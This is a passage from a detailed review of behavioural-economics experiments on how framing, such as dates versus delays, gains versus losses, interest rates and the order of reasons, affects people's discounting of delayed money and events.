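Query theory attributes the same asymmetry to which option people consider first. In *Asymmetric discounting of gains and losses*, Appelt, Hardisty and Weber (2011) eliminated the asymmetry by reversing that order, so better predictions don't prove that people feel a delay as lost time.

### Getting a loss over with

All these models assume that people prefer to delay losses, and differ only about how much they would pay to do so. In some cases, though, people would rather take a loss immediately. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to obtain or avoid five outcomes at various delays, up to ten years: gaining $4, losing $4, losing $1,000, receiving a non-lethal 110-volt electric shock, and getting a kiss from a film star of their choice.

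The students discounted both gains and losses of money in the ordinary way. But they would pay slightly more to avoid a shock three hours to three days away than an immediate one, and substantially more to avoid one a year or ten years away. They valued the kiss most when it was three days away. The sample was small and the shocks were imaginary, although Loewenstein cites earlier experiments with real shocks that had similar results.

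Loewenstein's explanation is that waiting has a value of its own. People dread a bad event and savour a good one, and they count those feelings along with the event. For a brief event, the model reduces to

V = U × [e^(-rT) + α(e^(-rT) − e^(-δT))/(δ − r)]

Here V is the present value of the event, U is its value if it happened now, T is the delay and r is the ordinary discount rate. The parameter α reflects how vividly a person can imagine the event, and a low δ means the person dwells even on things far in the future. The first term in the brackets represents the discounted event and the second represents the anticipation. A short delay makes a painful event worse whenever α is greater than r, because dread then builds up faster than discounting shrinks the pain.

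If r = 0.1, α = 0.3 and δ = 0.5 a year, the disutility of a shock is 1 unit if it happens now, 1.13 in a year, 1.16 in two years, 1.00 in five and 0.64 in ten. Someone with these values would put the shock off for ten years if they could, but would rather have it today if it had to happen within the next four. Loewenstein describes the same behaviour in people who avoid the dentist for as long as they can, then ask for the first available appointment when a reminder arrives.

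The model predicts that people will be most eager to get an unpleasant event over with when it is brief and easy to picture. Losing money is neither, which may be why the students discounted money losses normally.

Yet dread seems to matter for money too. *Temporal Discounting of Losses* (Hardisty, 2011) reports that almost everyone would rather gain $5 today than in a year, but that some people would rather lose $5 today and others in a year. Hardisty found lower discount rates for losses than for gains with financial, environmental and health outcomes, and attributes this to people disliking waiting for a loss more than they enjoy looking forward to a gain. The magnitude effect also disappeared or reversed for losses, so making the loss curve more elastic would not be enough to describe people's answers.

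When people differ this much, an average can mislead. If half of a group has a discount rate of 20% for losses and the other half has a rate of minus 10%, the average is 5%, a rate that nobody in the group has. Many questionnaires can't detect negative rates because the later loss is always larger than the immediate one. Someone who would pay extra to be rid of a bill today gives the same answers as someone who merely refuses to pay interest.

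### A result that depends on scoring

Heilman and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that people discount losses far more than gains. They gave 169 young adults a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller amount today and a larger one later. The amounts were gains for 84 of them and losses for the other 85, who chose, for example, between losing $54 today and losing $55 in 117 days. The average daily discount rate was 0.03 for gains and 0.21 for losses. Whether the amounts were gains or losses accounted for 61% of the variation in scores, a very large share for an experiment on wording.

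The conflict with earlier work probably comes from the scoring. Heilman and colleagues calculated k the same way in both groups, so choosing the smaller, immediate amount always raised it. This is correct for gains but reverses the scale for losses. For example, the hyperbolic formula makes losing $15 today equal to losing $35 in 13 days when k is about 0.1. Someone who chooses to lose the $15 today finds the delayed $35 worse, so 35/(1 + 13k) must be more than 15 and k must be below 0.1, but the scoring put it above 0.1.

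The highest rate the questionnaire can record is 0.25, so an average of 0.21 means that most people accepted the smaller loss today nearly every time. On the usual definition, they hardly discounted losses at all, which is an extreme form of the classical gain-loss asymmetry. Heilman and colleagues point out that taking the smaller loss at once was the rational answer in their loss version, but they still describe it as impulsive. Their data can't show whether people dreaded the later loss or just wanted to lose less, because the immediate loss was always the smaller one.

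The way the questions were asked is a less likely cause of the conflict. *Comparing mixed intertemporal tradeoffs with pure gains or pure losses* notes that matching tends to give lower discount rates than choosing, and Thaler used matching while Heilman and colleagues used choices. But Hardisty and colleagues found lower median discount rates for losses with every method they compared.

### Gains described as losses

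In the experiments on fines and shocks, people imagined ending up worse off. In other experiments, people imagine ending up better off, but part of their gain is described as a loss. Liu, Zhang and Geng (2023), in *The effect of chronic regulatory focus and social comparison*, told students to imagine that they were due ¥700 for taking part in a study. In the gain version, they chose, for example, between receiving ¥140 today and ¥385 after seven days. In the loss version, they chose between paying ¥560 of the ¥700 today and paying ¥315 after seven days, which would leave them with the same ¥140 or ¥385.

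Each student answered both versions and received a payment based on their choices. In the first experiment, with 83 students, the typical discount rate was about a third lower in the loss version. In a second experiment, with 92 students, it was about 70% lower. The difference in the first experiment appeared only in students who scored as "prevention-focused", meaning they were more concerned with avoiding losses and meeting obligations than with achieving gains. The effect size (d) was 0.60 for these students and 0.01 for the rest.

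But the two versions may not have been equivalent to the students. In the loss version, the later payment is also smaller, so anyone who thinks only about the payments has no reason to pay today. A student who imagines already holding the ¥700 would also keep all of it for another week by choosing to pay later. In the gain version, choosing to wait means having nothing until the week is up.

The background stories also differed. Liu and colleagues explained the missing money as tax in the gain version and as a penalty for the student's own mistake in the loss version. Guilt, or a wish to keep the penalty small, could have made people more likely to choose the ¥315. A cleaner experiment would give the same reason in both versions and say exactly when the ¥700 arrives.

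These details also explain why "loss" can mean such different things in two studies that use the same questionnaire. Heilman and colleagues made the smaller loss immediate, while Liu and colleagues delayed it. In both studies, people mostly moved towards the smaller loss, which counted as impulsive in the first and patient in the second.

### Adding a loss to both options

Adding the same immediate loss to both options can also make people more patient. Jiang, Hu and Zhu (2014), in *Introducing upfront losses as well as gains decreases impatience in intertemporal choices*, asked Chinese students to choose between rewards such as ¥210 in a week and ¥250 in five weeks. In an experiment that randomly assigned 209 students to see the choices with or without the added loss, those who saw the loss were more willing to wait. The exponential and hyperbolic models both predict that an identical loss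 on each side would make no difference, because they assume that people value each payment separately and add up the results.

It also happened in a within-person experiment with 106 students in which the loss attached to the later reward was ¥5 larger. For example, they could choose to lose ¥11 now and gain ¥210 in a week, or to lose ¥16 now and gain ¥250 in five weeks. The extra ¥5 loss should have pushed them towards the sooner reward.

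One possible explanation is that people subtract the loss from the reward. Losing ¥100 now and gaining either ¥120 in a week or ¥150 in four weeks would become a choice between ¥20 and ¥50, which makes the later reward look 2.5 times as large as the sooner one instead of 1.25 times. Jiang and colleagues tested this by attaching losses roughly in proportion to the rewards, so that subtraction would no longer favour waiting. Participants still became more patient. They also became more patient when an immediate gain was added to both options, which loss aversion can't explain.

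Jiang and colleagues suggest that any extra sum draws attention to the money and away from the wait. Alternatively, mentioning "now" may change how people compare the delays. They may otherwise count from the sooner reward's date, so that choosing between seven and ten weeks feels like choosing between no wait and three weeks. When "now" is mentioned, they may count both delays from today and see two long waits of similar length. An upfront loss might also make people think more carefully, but that would not explain why an upfront gain has the same effect.

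The money in these experiments was imaginary, and some of the losses ran to thousands of yuan. Researchers could test the effect with real money by deducting a small fee from each participant's payment on the day of the experiment, whichever reward the participant chose.

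## Experiments that reword the waiting time or the amount

A bank selling a savings bond on 5 December 2026 can say it pays out "in 18 months" or "on 5 June 2028". The first wording draws attention to the length of the wait, and the second to the day the money arrives. Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005) predicted in *Four Score and Seven Years from Now* that people would be more patient when they saw dates. They found this pattern, now called the date/delay effect, in all five experiments they ran in London.

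In the first, 86 students made four choices about imaginary money. One choice was between £370 and £450 nine months later. Some students saw the payment times as dates (26 September 2003 and 25 June 2004), some as delays in months (4 and 13), and the rest as delays in weeks (17 and 56). Students chose the larger, later sum 59% of the time with dates, 27% with months and 19% with weeks. The dates fell about two weeks earlier than the corresponding delays. Under the hyperbolic formula, that should have made the date group slightly less patient, so it can't explain why they were more patient.

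In the second experiment, which used matching, 160 students and visitors to a business centre filled in the missing amount or time that would make two payments equally attractive. Read and colleagues then worked out which option each answer favoured. For example, someone who finds £370 in October as good as £470 the following July would turn down £450 in July. By this measure, people favoured the later payment 48% of the time with dates and 24% with delays.

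The third experiment offered a chance of real money, and the gap was just as wide (65% versus 22%). But Read and colleagues paid only two of the 60 students, or one in 30. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that paying even one in ten was inadequate, so the experiment is fairly weak evidence about choices over real money.

In the fourth experiment, some students saw both the delay and the date, such as "in 4 months" with the date underneath. They chose the later payment 21% of the time, almost the same as students who saw only delays (19%), while students who saw only dates chose it 40% of the time.

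The fifth experiment examined the shape of the discount curve. A computer adjusted the amounts to find each person's indifference points over four successive periods of three months each for some participants and nine months each for others. People who saw the waits described as delays discounted less over the later periods than the earlier ones, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Those who saw dates discounted about equally over all four periods, as the exponential formula predicts. Every payment was at least a month away, so the experiment didn't test present bias. Still, the hyperbolic formula may fit most studies partly because most researchers describe waits as delays.

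The marketing researcher Robyn LeBoeuf also reported the effect in 2006. It doesn't seem to depend on the unit used to express the delay. Ortiz Fernández, Parra Oller and Cruz Rambaud (2025), in *Understanding the date–delay effect*, found it again among 155 Spanish students. The effect is well established, but its cause is less clear.

### Does a date feel closer?

One explanation is that people underestimate a wait when it is described by its end date. Sixteen months looks far longer than three because it is more than five times as long, but 29 August 2003 and 24 September 2004 look close together because their months and years are adjacent. This could also explain the results on the discount curve. Delays of 10 and 13 months look more alike than delays of one and four months, but two dates look no more alike when both are a year later.

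Read and colleagues tested this idea with a question unrelated to money. On 8 December they told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that a 12-week-old boy weighed 13 pounds. Students asked what he would weigh at 36 weeks guessed 29.3 pounds on average, while those asked what he would weigh on 5 May guessed 24.7 pounds. The date group seems to have imagined less time for growth. However, 5 May is 21 weeks after 8 December, so the boy would have been 33 weeks old, not 36. At the rate of growth the first group imagined, this three-week difference accounts for about two of the 4.6 pounds between the average guesses.

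Other researchers had earlier asked one group to rate dates and another to rate delays on a scale from "very short" to "very long", and the dates were rated as shorter. *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting* (Bröder and Krauß, 2026) points out that two groups may use the same scale differently. In a test of 98 people with a similar scale, one group rated "3 h and 50 min" and the other rated "2 and a half days", and the first group gave the longer rating.

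Bröder and Krauß therefore used a task with correct answers. Participants saw a delay and a date side by side, such as "21 days" and "January 29", and had six seconds to decide which period was shorter. The two periods always differed in length. In the first study, 140 people judged 90 pairs each. The date marked the shorter period in half of the pairs, but people picked it 64% of the time.

To measure the bias, Bröder and Krauß plotted how often people judged the wait until a date to be shorter than a delay, against the length of the delay as a percentage of the true time until the date. Someone with no bias would pick each equally often at 100%, when the two periods were the same length. People actually split evenly at 83.2%, known as the point of subjective equality, so a delay of about 83 days felt as long as the wait until a date 100 days away.

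That estimate is shaky because it comes from extending the curve beyond the data. The delays in the study were always at least 85% as long as the wait until the date. People may also have just liked picking dates. In a second study, with 80 people, Bröder and Krauß used a much wider range of differences and asked half the participants which period was longer. Dates still seemed closer, but by only about 7% (the point of subjective equality was 93.2%). Bröder and Krauß trust this smaller figure more.

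### Is the bias large enough?

A bias of 7% is probably too small to explain the whole effect. In *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice*, Keidel, Schröder and colleagues (2024) had 31 students in Germany answer the same 27 questions with dates and with delays in a brain scanner. The students discounted later rewards less when they saw dates, though the effect was modest (d = 0.33). Converting the reported logarithms gives a typical daily discount rate of about 0.0033 with dates and 0.0051 with delays. Under the hyperbolic formula, €100 in 100 days was worth about €75 today with a date and €66 with a delay.

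Both discounting formulas multiply the rate k by the delay D, so a wait that feels 7% shorter has the same effect as a 7% lower discount rate. The students' rate was about 36% lower with dates, and even a bias of 17% would explain less than half of that. The comparison is rough because it combines different people and tasks, but it suggests that something else is also involved.

The reason dates make people more patient may depend on the length of the wait. *From Distance to Ambiguity Perception* (2026) reports five experiments with waits of 15, 105 and 450 days, in which people were more patient at both short and long waits when they saw a date instead of a delay. At 15 days, the date felt closer than the delay, and this statistically accounted for the extra patience. At 450 days, the two felt equally far away, but people found the timing more ambiguous when they saw a date, and that ambiguity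 statistically accounted for the effect. People may give less weight to a wait that feels vague when they compare it with an exact sum of money.

This doesn't quite match the second study by Bröder and Krauß, in which the bias grew with the length of the wait, from about 3% for the shortest third of the delays to 11% for the longest third. But the longest delay in that study was 129 days, so the bias could still disappear before 450 days.

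### What people look at

Read and colleagues originally suspected that dates direct attention to the reward and away from the wait. They also suggested that dates change how people decide. People can trade months against pounds because both are simple numbers, but dates are harder to use this way, so people may give up on the trade-off and take the larger sum. Neither idea easily explains the matching results, because people who have to fill in a missing figure can't just pick the larger sum.

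Eye movements also count against the first idea. In *Attentional Mechanisms of the Date/Delay Effect in Intertemporal Choice*, Keidel, Murawski and Ettinger (2024) found that when times were shown as dates, participants looked longer at the times but not at the rewards. The scanner study found the same, though only 18 people had usable eye data, and they also looked back and forth between the two times more often. Dates may simply take longer to read. In the first study, the difference between the two rewards still affected choices more when people saw dates, so people may give money more weight without looking at it more. The scanner study didn't find this stronger effect on choices.

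In the scanner, dates produced more activity than delays in the precuneus and angular gyrus, areas that are active when people remember or imagine particular events. The students may have been picturing the day of the payment. But these areas are active in many other tasks, so the evidence for this is weak.

Students with a smaller date/delay effect had more activity in frontal areas when they saw dates, which Keidel and colleagues think could reflect mental arithmetic. Someone who converts a date into a number of days has in effect seen both the date and the delay, and people in the London experiment who saw both were as impatient as those who saw only the delay.

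### Spelling out the zeros

In 2008 the psychologists Eran Magen, Carol Dweck and James Gross compared two wordings of a choice between a sooner and a later payment. The usual wording offers $5 today or $6.20 in 26 days. The explicit-zero wording also states when each option pays nothing. The sooner option becomes "$5 today and $0 in 26 days", and the later one likewise mentions that the person gets $0 today. The payments were the same, but people who saw the zeros were more willing to wait.

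The zeros add no information, because the usual question already implies them. *Framing Effects in Intertemporal Choice* (Faralla, Novarese and Ardizzone, 2017) describes one interpretation, that the zeros remind people what they give up by choosing each option. Radu and colleagues argued in 2011 that the wording shifts attention in time, because a person considering the $5 also has to think about the day when they will receive nothing.

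The explicit-zero effect seems real but small. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* (Ballard, Aydogan and colleagues, 2018) measured it in 27 people, who also made choices about larger sums. Stating the zeros explained roughly 6% of the variation in discount rates (measured by generalised eta squared) in a first session and 3% in a later one, when a follow-up test could not rule out chance. Raising the amounts explained 39% and 27%. The explicit-zero effect may fade as people get used to the task, but with so few participants the drop could be due to chance.

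### Dollars, percentages and interest rates

The reward for waiting can also be described in several ways. Read, Frederick and Scholten (2012), in *DRIFT*, give three versions of one choice:

- $100 now, or an extra $33 in three years
- $100 now, or an extra 33% after three years
- $100 now, or an extra 10% interest a year for three years

The interest is compounded, so $100 grows to $110, then $121, then $133.10. All three versions offer the same money on the same day, apart from ten cents of rounding. But changing the sum or the wait affects the figures in each version differently, as the table shows for an interest rate of 10%.

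| Sum and wait | Extra dollars | Total percentage | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for 1 year | $10 | 10% | 10% |
| $100 for 3 years | $33 | 33% | 10% |
| $100 for 10 years | $159 | 159% | 10% |
| $10,000 for 3 years | $3,310 | 33% | 10% |

In the DRIFT model, a person considers several arguments for waiting and weighs them against the length of the wait. The person waits if

w_D·D + w_R·R + w_I·I + w_F·F > w_T·T

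Here D is the difference in dollars, R the ratio of the extra money to the original sum, I the yearly interest rate, F (for finance) the degree to which the offer looks like an investment, and T the time. Each w is how much attention the person gives to that feature. Attention is limited, so wording that emphasises one feature reduces the weight on the others. Someone who looks only at dollars will find $3,310 much more tempting than $33 and will seem more patient about large sums, while someone who looks only at the interest rate will treat the two offers alike.

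Read and colleagues tested the model in four online experiments with imaginary money. In the second, 630 people chose between taking a sum now, either $700 or $70,000, and receiving more later. For example, one group could invest the money "to receive an additional $88 in 3 years", while another could invest it at 4% a year for three years. The table shows how often each group chose to wait.

| Wait | $700, extra dollars | $700, yearly rate | $70,000, extra dollars | $70,000, yearly rate |
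|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23% | 50% | 66% | 65% |
| 3 years | 20% | 43% | 64% | 55% |
| 10 years | 30% | 39% | 62% | 48% |

Stating the return as an interest rate instead of a dollar amount made people more patient about $700 and less patient about $70,000. With a one-year wait, though, it made no real difference to choices about the larger sum. An extra $88 on $700 looks small, but the same return on $70,000 is more than $8,700. Both are a 4% rate, so people who saw only the rate had less reason to treat the sums differently. The magnitude effect, the difference in patience between the larger and smaller sums, was 35 percentage points when people saw dollar amounts and 12 when they saw rates.

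The rate wording also reversed the usual effect of a longer delay. At a constant interest rate, hyperbolic discounters should become more willing to wait as the delay grows, because the reward compounds while their discount rate falls. People who saw the total percentage did, but those who saw the yearly rate became less willing.

The word "invest" also made people more willing to wait. When Read and colleagues left it out of the dollar version, the share who would wait a year with $70,000 fell from 66% to 47%.

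In a third experiment, some people saw both the extra dollars and the yearly rate, and their answers fell in between. For $70,000 over ten years, 72% chose to wait when shown the dollars, 52% when shown the rate and 61% when shown both. Borrowers often see both kinds of figure. Read and colleagues cite a British lender that advertised a £265 loan with "interest & fees" of £45.52 and a legally required annual rate of 4,214%. The loan looks fairly cheap judged by the fee but ruinous judged by the rate.

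### Answering in percentages

*Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* (Anvari, Verdeș and Marchiori, 2022) tested the same idea with matching. In four online studies, people in Britain imagined being owed a small or a large sum, such as £15 or £1,500, because of a tax error. They named the bonus that would make payment in three months as good as payment now. Half answered in pounds and half in percentages. Other participants imagined owing the money and named the fee they would pay to delay.

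The third study had 593 participants and used sums of £45 and £1,300. People who answered in pounds asked for a bonus 40 percentage points higher on the small sum than on the large one (effect size 0.56). For those who answered in percentages, the gap was 8 points (effect size 0.15). The magnitude effect was smaller with percentages in all four studies, for both gains and losses, though some estimates were very imprecise.

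Percentages might only have helped people notice that their two answers were inconsistent. Anvari and colleagues checked this by looking only at each person's first answer. Among these first answers, the gap for gains in the third study was 60 points in pounds but absent in percentages, so a wish to be consistent can't be the whole explanation.

Rules of thumb could still explain part of the result. Someone who writes "10" in every box is asking for 67% on £15 and 0.7% on £1,500 if the box is in pounds, but 10% on both if it is in percentages. Such answers would produce the result even if people valued money the same way in both cases.

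The results are hard to reconcile with Loewenstein and Prelec's explanation of the magnitude effect, which relies on the shape of the value curve, because a curve that relates money to value should be the same whether people answer in pounds or percentages. Ballard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after using magnetic pulses to disrupt a frontal brain area involved in self-control. The magnitude effect shrank in 26 of the 27 participants, mainly because people became less patient about large sums. The researchers think large sums make people exert more self-control. Their explanation is compatible with the DRIFT model, since a large difference in dollars may make people stop and think.

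### Calling the difference a penalty

Faralla and colleagues described the money people lose by choosing the sooner reward as a penalty. In the standard version of one question, students chose between €55 today and €75 in 61 days. In the penalty version, they chose between €75 in 61 days and "€55 today with a penalty of €20". Students had lower discount rates with the penalty wording in one study with imaginary money and two with real money. Faralla and colleagues conclude that even very simple information about the money people give up can make them more patient.

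The arithmetic alone probably doesn't explain this. In the first DRIFT experiment, Read and colleagues told some people the total they would receive after investing $70,000 for a year, such as $75,600, and told others only that they would earn $5,600. The two groups were about equally patient, so stating the difference outright had no clear effect. The effect here may come from the word "penalty", which makes the difference feel like a loss and suggests that taking the money now is a mistake. Some students may also have taken the offer literally and subtracted €20 from the €55, which would leave only €35.

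The effect seems to carry over to later questions. Faralla, Migheli and Novarese (2025), in *Framing Effects in Intertemporal Choices*, ran three online experiments with 230, 258 and 143 students. After a first set of questions, everyone answered a few standard ones that didn't mention a penalty. Students who had seen the penalty wording first were still more patient. They may have learned to notice what they were giving up, or they may just have stayed as patient as they had been earlier, as people seem to do after seeing a choice list.

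### When a different answer is reasonable

Changing an answer because of the wording is a mistake only if the two wordings give people the same information. A promise to pay "on 3 August" may sound firmer than a promise to pay "in two months", which would be a good reason to be more patient. Read and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that it explains their results. If vague wording made both payments 80% certain, for example, each would lose a fifth of its value and the choice between them would not change. This argument is incomplete, because people may doubt later payments more. The students who saw both descriptions provide better evidence, because they had a firm date yet were as impatient as those who saw only the delay.

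A wording can also save people a calculation. Suppose one person has savings that earn 3% a year and another has a credit card debt that charges 18%. If both can choose between $100 now and $133 in three years, the saver should wait and the borrower should take the money and pay off some of the debt. To work this out from the dollar amounts, they would have to divide 133 by 100, take the cube root and subtract one. If the offer is stated as 10% a year, they only have to compare that with their own rate. A person who answers the two versions differently may have the same preferences in both cases but understand one version better.

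This could explain why stating the choice as an interest rate reduces the magnitude effect, since the comparison with a savings account or a credit card is the same for $700 as for $70,000. The trouble of collecting a payment can't explain why the wording changes the size of the effect. Cashing a cheque for $100 takes as long as cashing one for $100,000, so small payments involve proportionally more trouble, but this is equally true in both wordings.

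It is harder to say whether people who saw the rate made better decisions about long waits. They may have had good reason to avoid locking money away for ten years, but they may also have failed to realise how much it would grow. At 10% a year, $100 becomes $259 after ten years, but someone who adds $10 for each year would expect only $200, so the dollar wording would be more informative for that person.

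Showing people both descriptions can reveal what each wording leaves out. When people saw both dollar amounts and interest rates, their answers fell between those given for either one alone, as would happen if each figure added information that the other lacked. People shown both a date and a delay answered as if they had seen only the delay. Dates therefore seem to make people more patient only when the length of the wait isn't shown, which makes it hard to defend the extra patience as a response to better information.

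## Studies that trace what people think about and look at while choosing

People's choices can show that wording matters but not why. The delay-speedup asymmetry, for example, could come from loss aversion, from a dislike of losing time, or from a habit of thinking about one option first. To tell such explanations apart, some researchers also record people's thoughts, eye movements, mouse movements or brain activity as they decide.

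### Query theory

Query theory is the view that people choose by listing reasons for one option at a time, and that they list more reasons for the option they consider first. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, used it to explain why people ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it. Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, applied it to delayed rewards.

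A woman who is due a $50 gift certificate today might be offered a larger one in three months instead. On this view, she asks herself why she should take the certificate now and then why she should wait, in that order because today's certificate is the default, the option she will get if she changes nothing. Recalling reasons for taking it now makes reasons for waiting harder to recall. Memory researchers call this output interference, and they see it when people who have memorised a list recall part of it and then struggle with the rest. She ends up with more reasons for taking the certificate now, so she wants a lot of extra money to wait. If she had been due the larger certificate in three months, she would have started with reasons for waiting and ended up with more of those.

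### Scoring the order of thoughts

Weber and colleagues tested this with 176 online volunteers. Half could delay a $50 Amazon certificate by three months, and half could speed up a $75 certificate due in three months. Only one participant, picked in advance, would receive a certificate. Before choosing, everyone typed their thoughts about the decision, an average of 3.6 each. They worked through a choice list, and later marked each thought as favouring the certificate now, the certificate later or neither.

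The usual delay-speedup asymmetry appeared. Judging by the average answers, people considering a delay valued $100 in three months at about $76 today, while people considering a speedup valued it at about $87.

To measure the order of the thoughts, Weber and colleagues used the standardised median rank difference:

SMRD = 2 × (MR_p − MR_i)/n

Here MR_p is the median position of the patient thoughts in a person's list, MR_i is the median position of the impatient ones, and n is the number of thoughts. Suppose a man types four thoughts: he could buy a book tonight, he might lose the certificate if he waits, the later certificate is worth more, and he doesn't need anything now. The first two thoughts are impatient, with a median position of 1.5, and the last two are patient, with a median position of 3.5. His score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5)/4 = 1. If both patient thoughts had come first, his score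 would be −1. If one had come first and the other last, both medians would be 2.5 and his score would be 0.

Three impatient thoughts followed by one patient thought would also score 1, so the score reflects the order of the thoughts but not the number of each kind. Weber and colleagues therefore also looked at the share of impatient thoughts.

The average score was 0.22 for people considering a delay and −0.18 for people considering a speedup, so each group tended to start with reasons for its default. Impatient thoughts made up 39% of the list in the delay group and 28% in the speedup group. A measure combining order and share correlated at 0.54 with how much people discounted. But when Weber and colleagues controlled for this measure, the estimated effect of the wording fell only from 0.34 to 0.26, so the listed thoughts account for about a quarter of the effect.

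These results are correlations, and people may have decided first and then typed reasons to justify their choice. A thought list also leaves out anything people don't notice or don't bother to type. Because each person lists only three or four thoughts, one stray thought can change their score a lot.

Weber and colleagues used a memory test in another experiment to try to get around the problem of justification. Eighty-nine people chose between certificates, and about half then sorted 20 short statements as quickly as they could. Ten were reasons earlier participants had given for such a choice, five for each option, and ten came from other decisions ("the mug is dusty"). People who had considered a delay were quicker to recognise reasons for taking the certificate now, and those who had considered a speedup were quicker to recognise reasons for waiting.

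That pattern fits output interference, but the sorting came after the choice, so people may have been quicker to recognise reasons that agreed with it. Weber and colleagues also accept that difficulty switching from one question to the other could produce the same result.

### Reversing the order

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Weber and colleagues controlled the order in which 112 people listed reasons for each certificate. They randomly assigned half to list reasons for the default first, as query theory holds that people do naturally, and half to list reasons for the alternative first. The delay-speedup asymmetry was large when people started with the default, but much smaller and no longer statistically significant when they started with the alternative.

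Weber and colleagues regard query theory as an account of the mental steps that produce loss aversion. If loss aversion is simply a feeling that giving something up hurts, it is hard to see why the order of the reasons should matter.

In *Asymmetric discounting of gains and losses*, Appelt, Hardisty and Weber extended the theory to losses. Their first study analysed data from 607 people who imagined either receiving a gift certificate or paying a parking fine. For fines, the asymmetry reversed, as it had in earlier studies. On average, people who could delay a fine considered paying $100 in three months as bad as paying $100 today, while people who could speed up a fine considered it only as bad as paying about $87 today.

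Query theory explains this reversal without any extra assumption. Someone who is due to pay today thinks first of reasons to pay today, such as being rid of the fine. More thoughts favoring today were associated with higher discount rates for gains and lower ones for losses. These thoughts accounted for about two-thirds of the wording's effect on gains but only about an eighth of its effect on losses.

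Appelt and colleagues then repeated the reversal experiment with both gains and losses. The table converts the average discount rates from the two experiments into the value today of $100 in three months. For losses, a higher figure means people took the later fine more seriously.

| Experiment | Default first, delay | Default first, speedup | Alternative first, delay | Alternative first, speedup |
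|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues, gains | $73 | $89 | $80 | $83 |
| Appelt and colleagues, gains | $76 | $87 | $80 | $82 |
| Appelt and colleagues, losses | $101 | $90 | $93 | $88 |

The results for gains are very similar. For losses, about half of the gap remained after the reversal. Both teams tested the two orders separately, but the gap can be significant in one group and not in the other by chance alone. A fairer test divides the change in the gap by its standard error. The result, a z score, is unlikely to exceed about 2 by chance. The published figures give a z of roughly 2.6 for gains in the original experiment, 1.9 for gains in the repeat and 0.8 for losses. The order of reasons therefore probably affects choices about gains, but the evidence that it affects choices about losses is weak.

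The repeat has other limitations. Appelt and colleagues excluded 338 of the 617 people they recruited, including 182 who failed an attention check and 40 who listed the wrong kind of reasons. Removing people who didn't follow the instructions can undo random assignment, for example if impatient people found it hardest to start with reasons for waiting. But similar numbers listed the wrong reasons in both orders, and the pattern remained, though weaker, when Appelt and colleagues put the careless participants back in. Both experiments used the same online panel at Columbia University, and Weber worked on both, so the second isn't an independent replication.

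Demand characteristics could also have played a part, since a person who has to begin with reasons for waiting may take this as a hint that waiting is the better answer. People discounted gains more than losses in either order, so the order of reasons doesn't explain that difference. People listed more reasons to act now when they faced a fine, whichever date was the default. Appelt and colleagues suggest that losses make the default stronger, but a stronger default should have produced more reasons to pay later when paying later was the default. A simpler explanation seems to be that people wanted to get the fine over with.

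### Two ways of searching

Someone choosing between $42.40 today and $48.80 in four weeks has two amounts and two delays to consider. The discounting formulas suggest that people read each amount together with its delay, while attribute-based models, such as Scholten and Read's, suggest that they compare amount with amount and delay with delay.

Reeck, Wall and Johnson (2017), in *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, examined which of these people do. They hid the four facts behind boxes on a screen, and 193 online participants uncovered one at a time by moving the mouse over it. The usual way to score such movements is the Payne index:

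Payne index = (moves within an option − moves between options)/(total of both)

A move within an option goes from an amount to its delay, and a move between options goes from one amount to the other or one delay to the other. Someone who makes two moves within options and six between them scores (2 − 6)/8, or −0.5.

Each person searched in much the same way from one choice to the next, but people differed a great deal from one another. They fell into similarly sized groups of "comparative" searchers, who moved mostly between options, and "integrative" searchers, who moved mostly within them. Reeck and colleagues estimated that comparative searchers were about 60% more likely to choose the later reward. Comparative searchers were also more patient when the choice was worded as a speedup than as a delay, while the wording made no clear difference to integrative searchers.

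Patient people might compare amounts because they care about money, in which case patience would cause the search pattern rather than result from it. Reeck and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that changed how 207 new participants searched. For one randomly chosen group, boxes opened after a one-second lag when the person moved within an option, which encouraged them to compare options. For the other group, the lag followed moves between options, which encouraged them to integrate the information within each option. The lags worked, and the average Payne index was −0.85 in the first group and 0.87 in the second.

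People in the comparative group were more patient. Reeck and colleagues estimate from participants' choices that this group would have wanted at least $820 today instead of $1,000 in a month, while the integrative group would have accepted $725. These amounts correspond to monthly discount rates of about 0.22 and 0.38 under the hyperbolic formula. Only six of the 207 participants worked out what the lags were for, even when forced to guess, so demand characteristics are unlikely to explain the difference.

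This is good causal evidence that the way people search affects their patience. We can't tell from it whether comparing made people more patient or integrating made them less patient, because every participant faced lags of one kind or the other. Reeck and colleagues favour the idea that comparing makes people notice how much money they give up by taking the sooner reward, and the explicit-zero wording may do the same.

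There is weaker evidence that the way people search affects how strongly wording influences them. Across all the choices in the second experiment, the delay-speedup asymmetry was no larger in the comparative group. It was larger only when Reeck and colleagues excluded choices in which people had avoided the lag by moving diagonally, from one option's amount to the other's delay. Participants chose whether to do this, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining choices are comparable between the groups.

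If the link between comparative search and the effect of wording is real, it is harder to explain with query theory, in which people consider one option and then the other. That process seems closer to integrative search, yet the wording affected comparative searchers. Scholten and Read's model, in which people react to a gain or loss of time, fits this result more easily. But people may not read four facts on a screen in the same order that reasons come to mind, so both accounts could still be right.

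### Looking at the amount first

Amasino, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Amount and time exert independent influences on intertemporal choice*, tracked the eye movements of 117 young adults, then repeated the study with 100 more. Each participant chose 141 times between an amount up to $10 today and $10 after a delay ranging from a day to a year, and received a payment based on one of those choices.

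Amasino and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence builds up in steps of a hundredth of a second until there is enough to decide. In simplified form, with positive evidence favouring the later reward, each step is

new evidence = old evidence + a × (difference in amount) − t × (difference in delay) + noise

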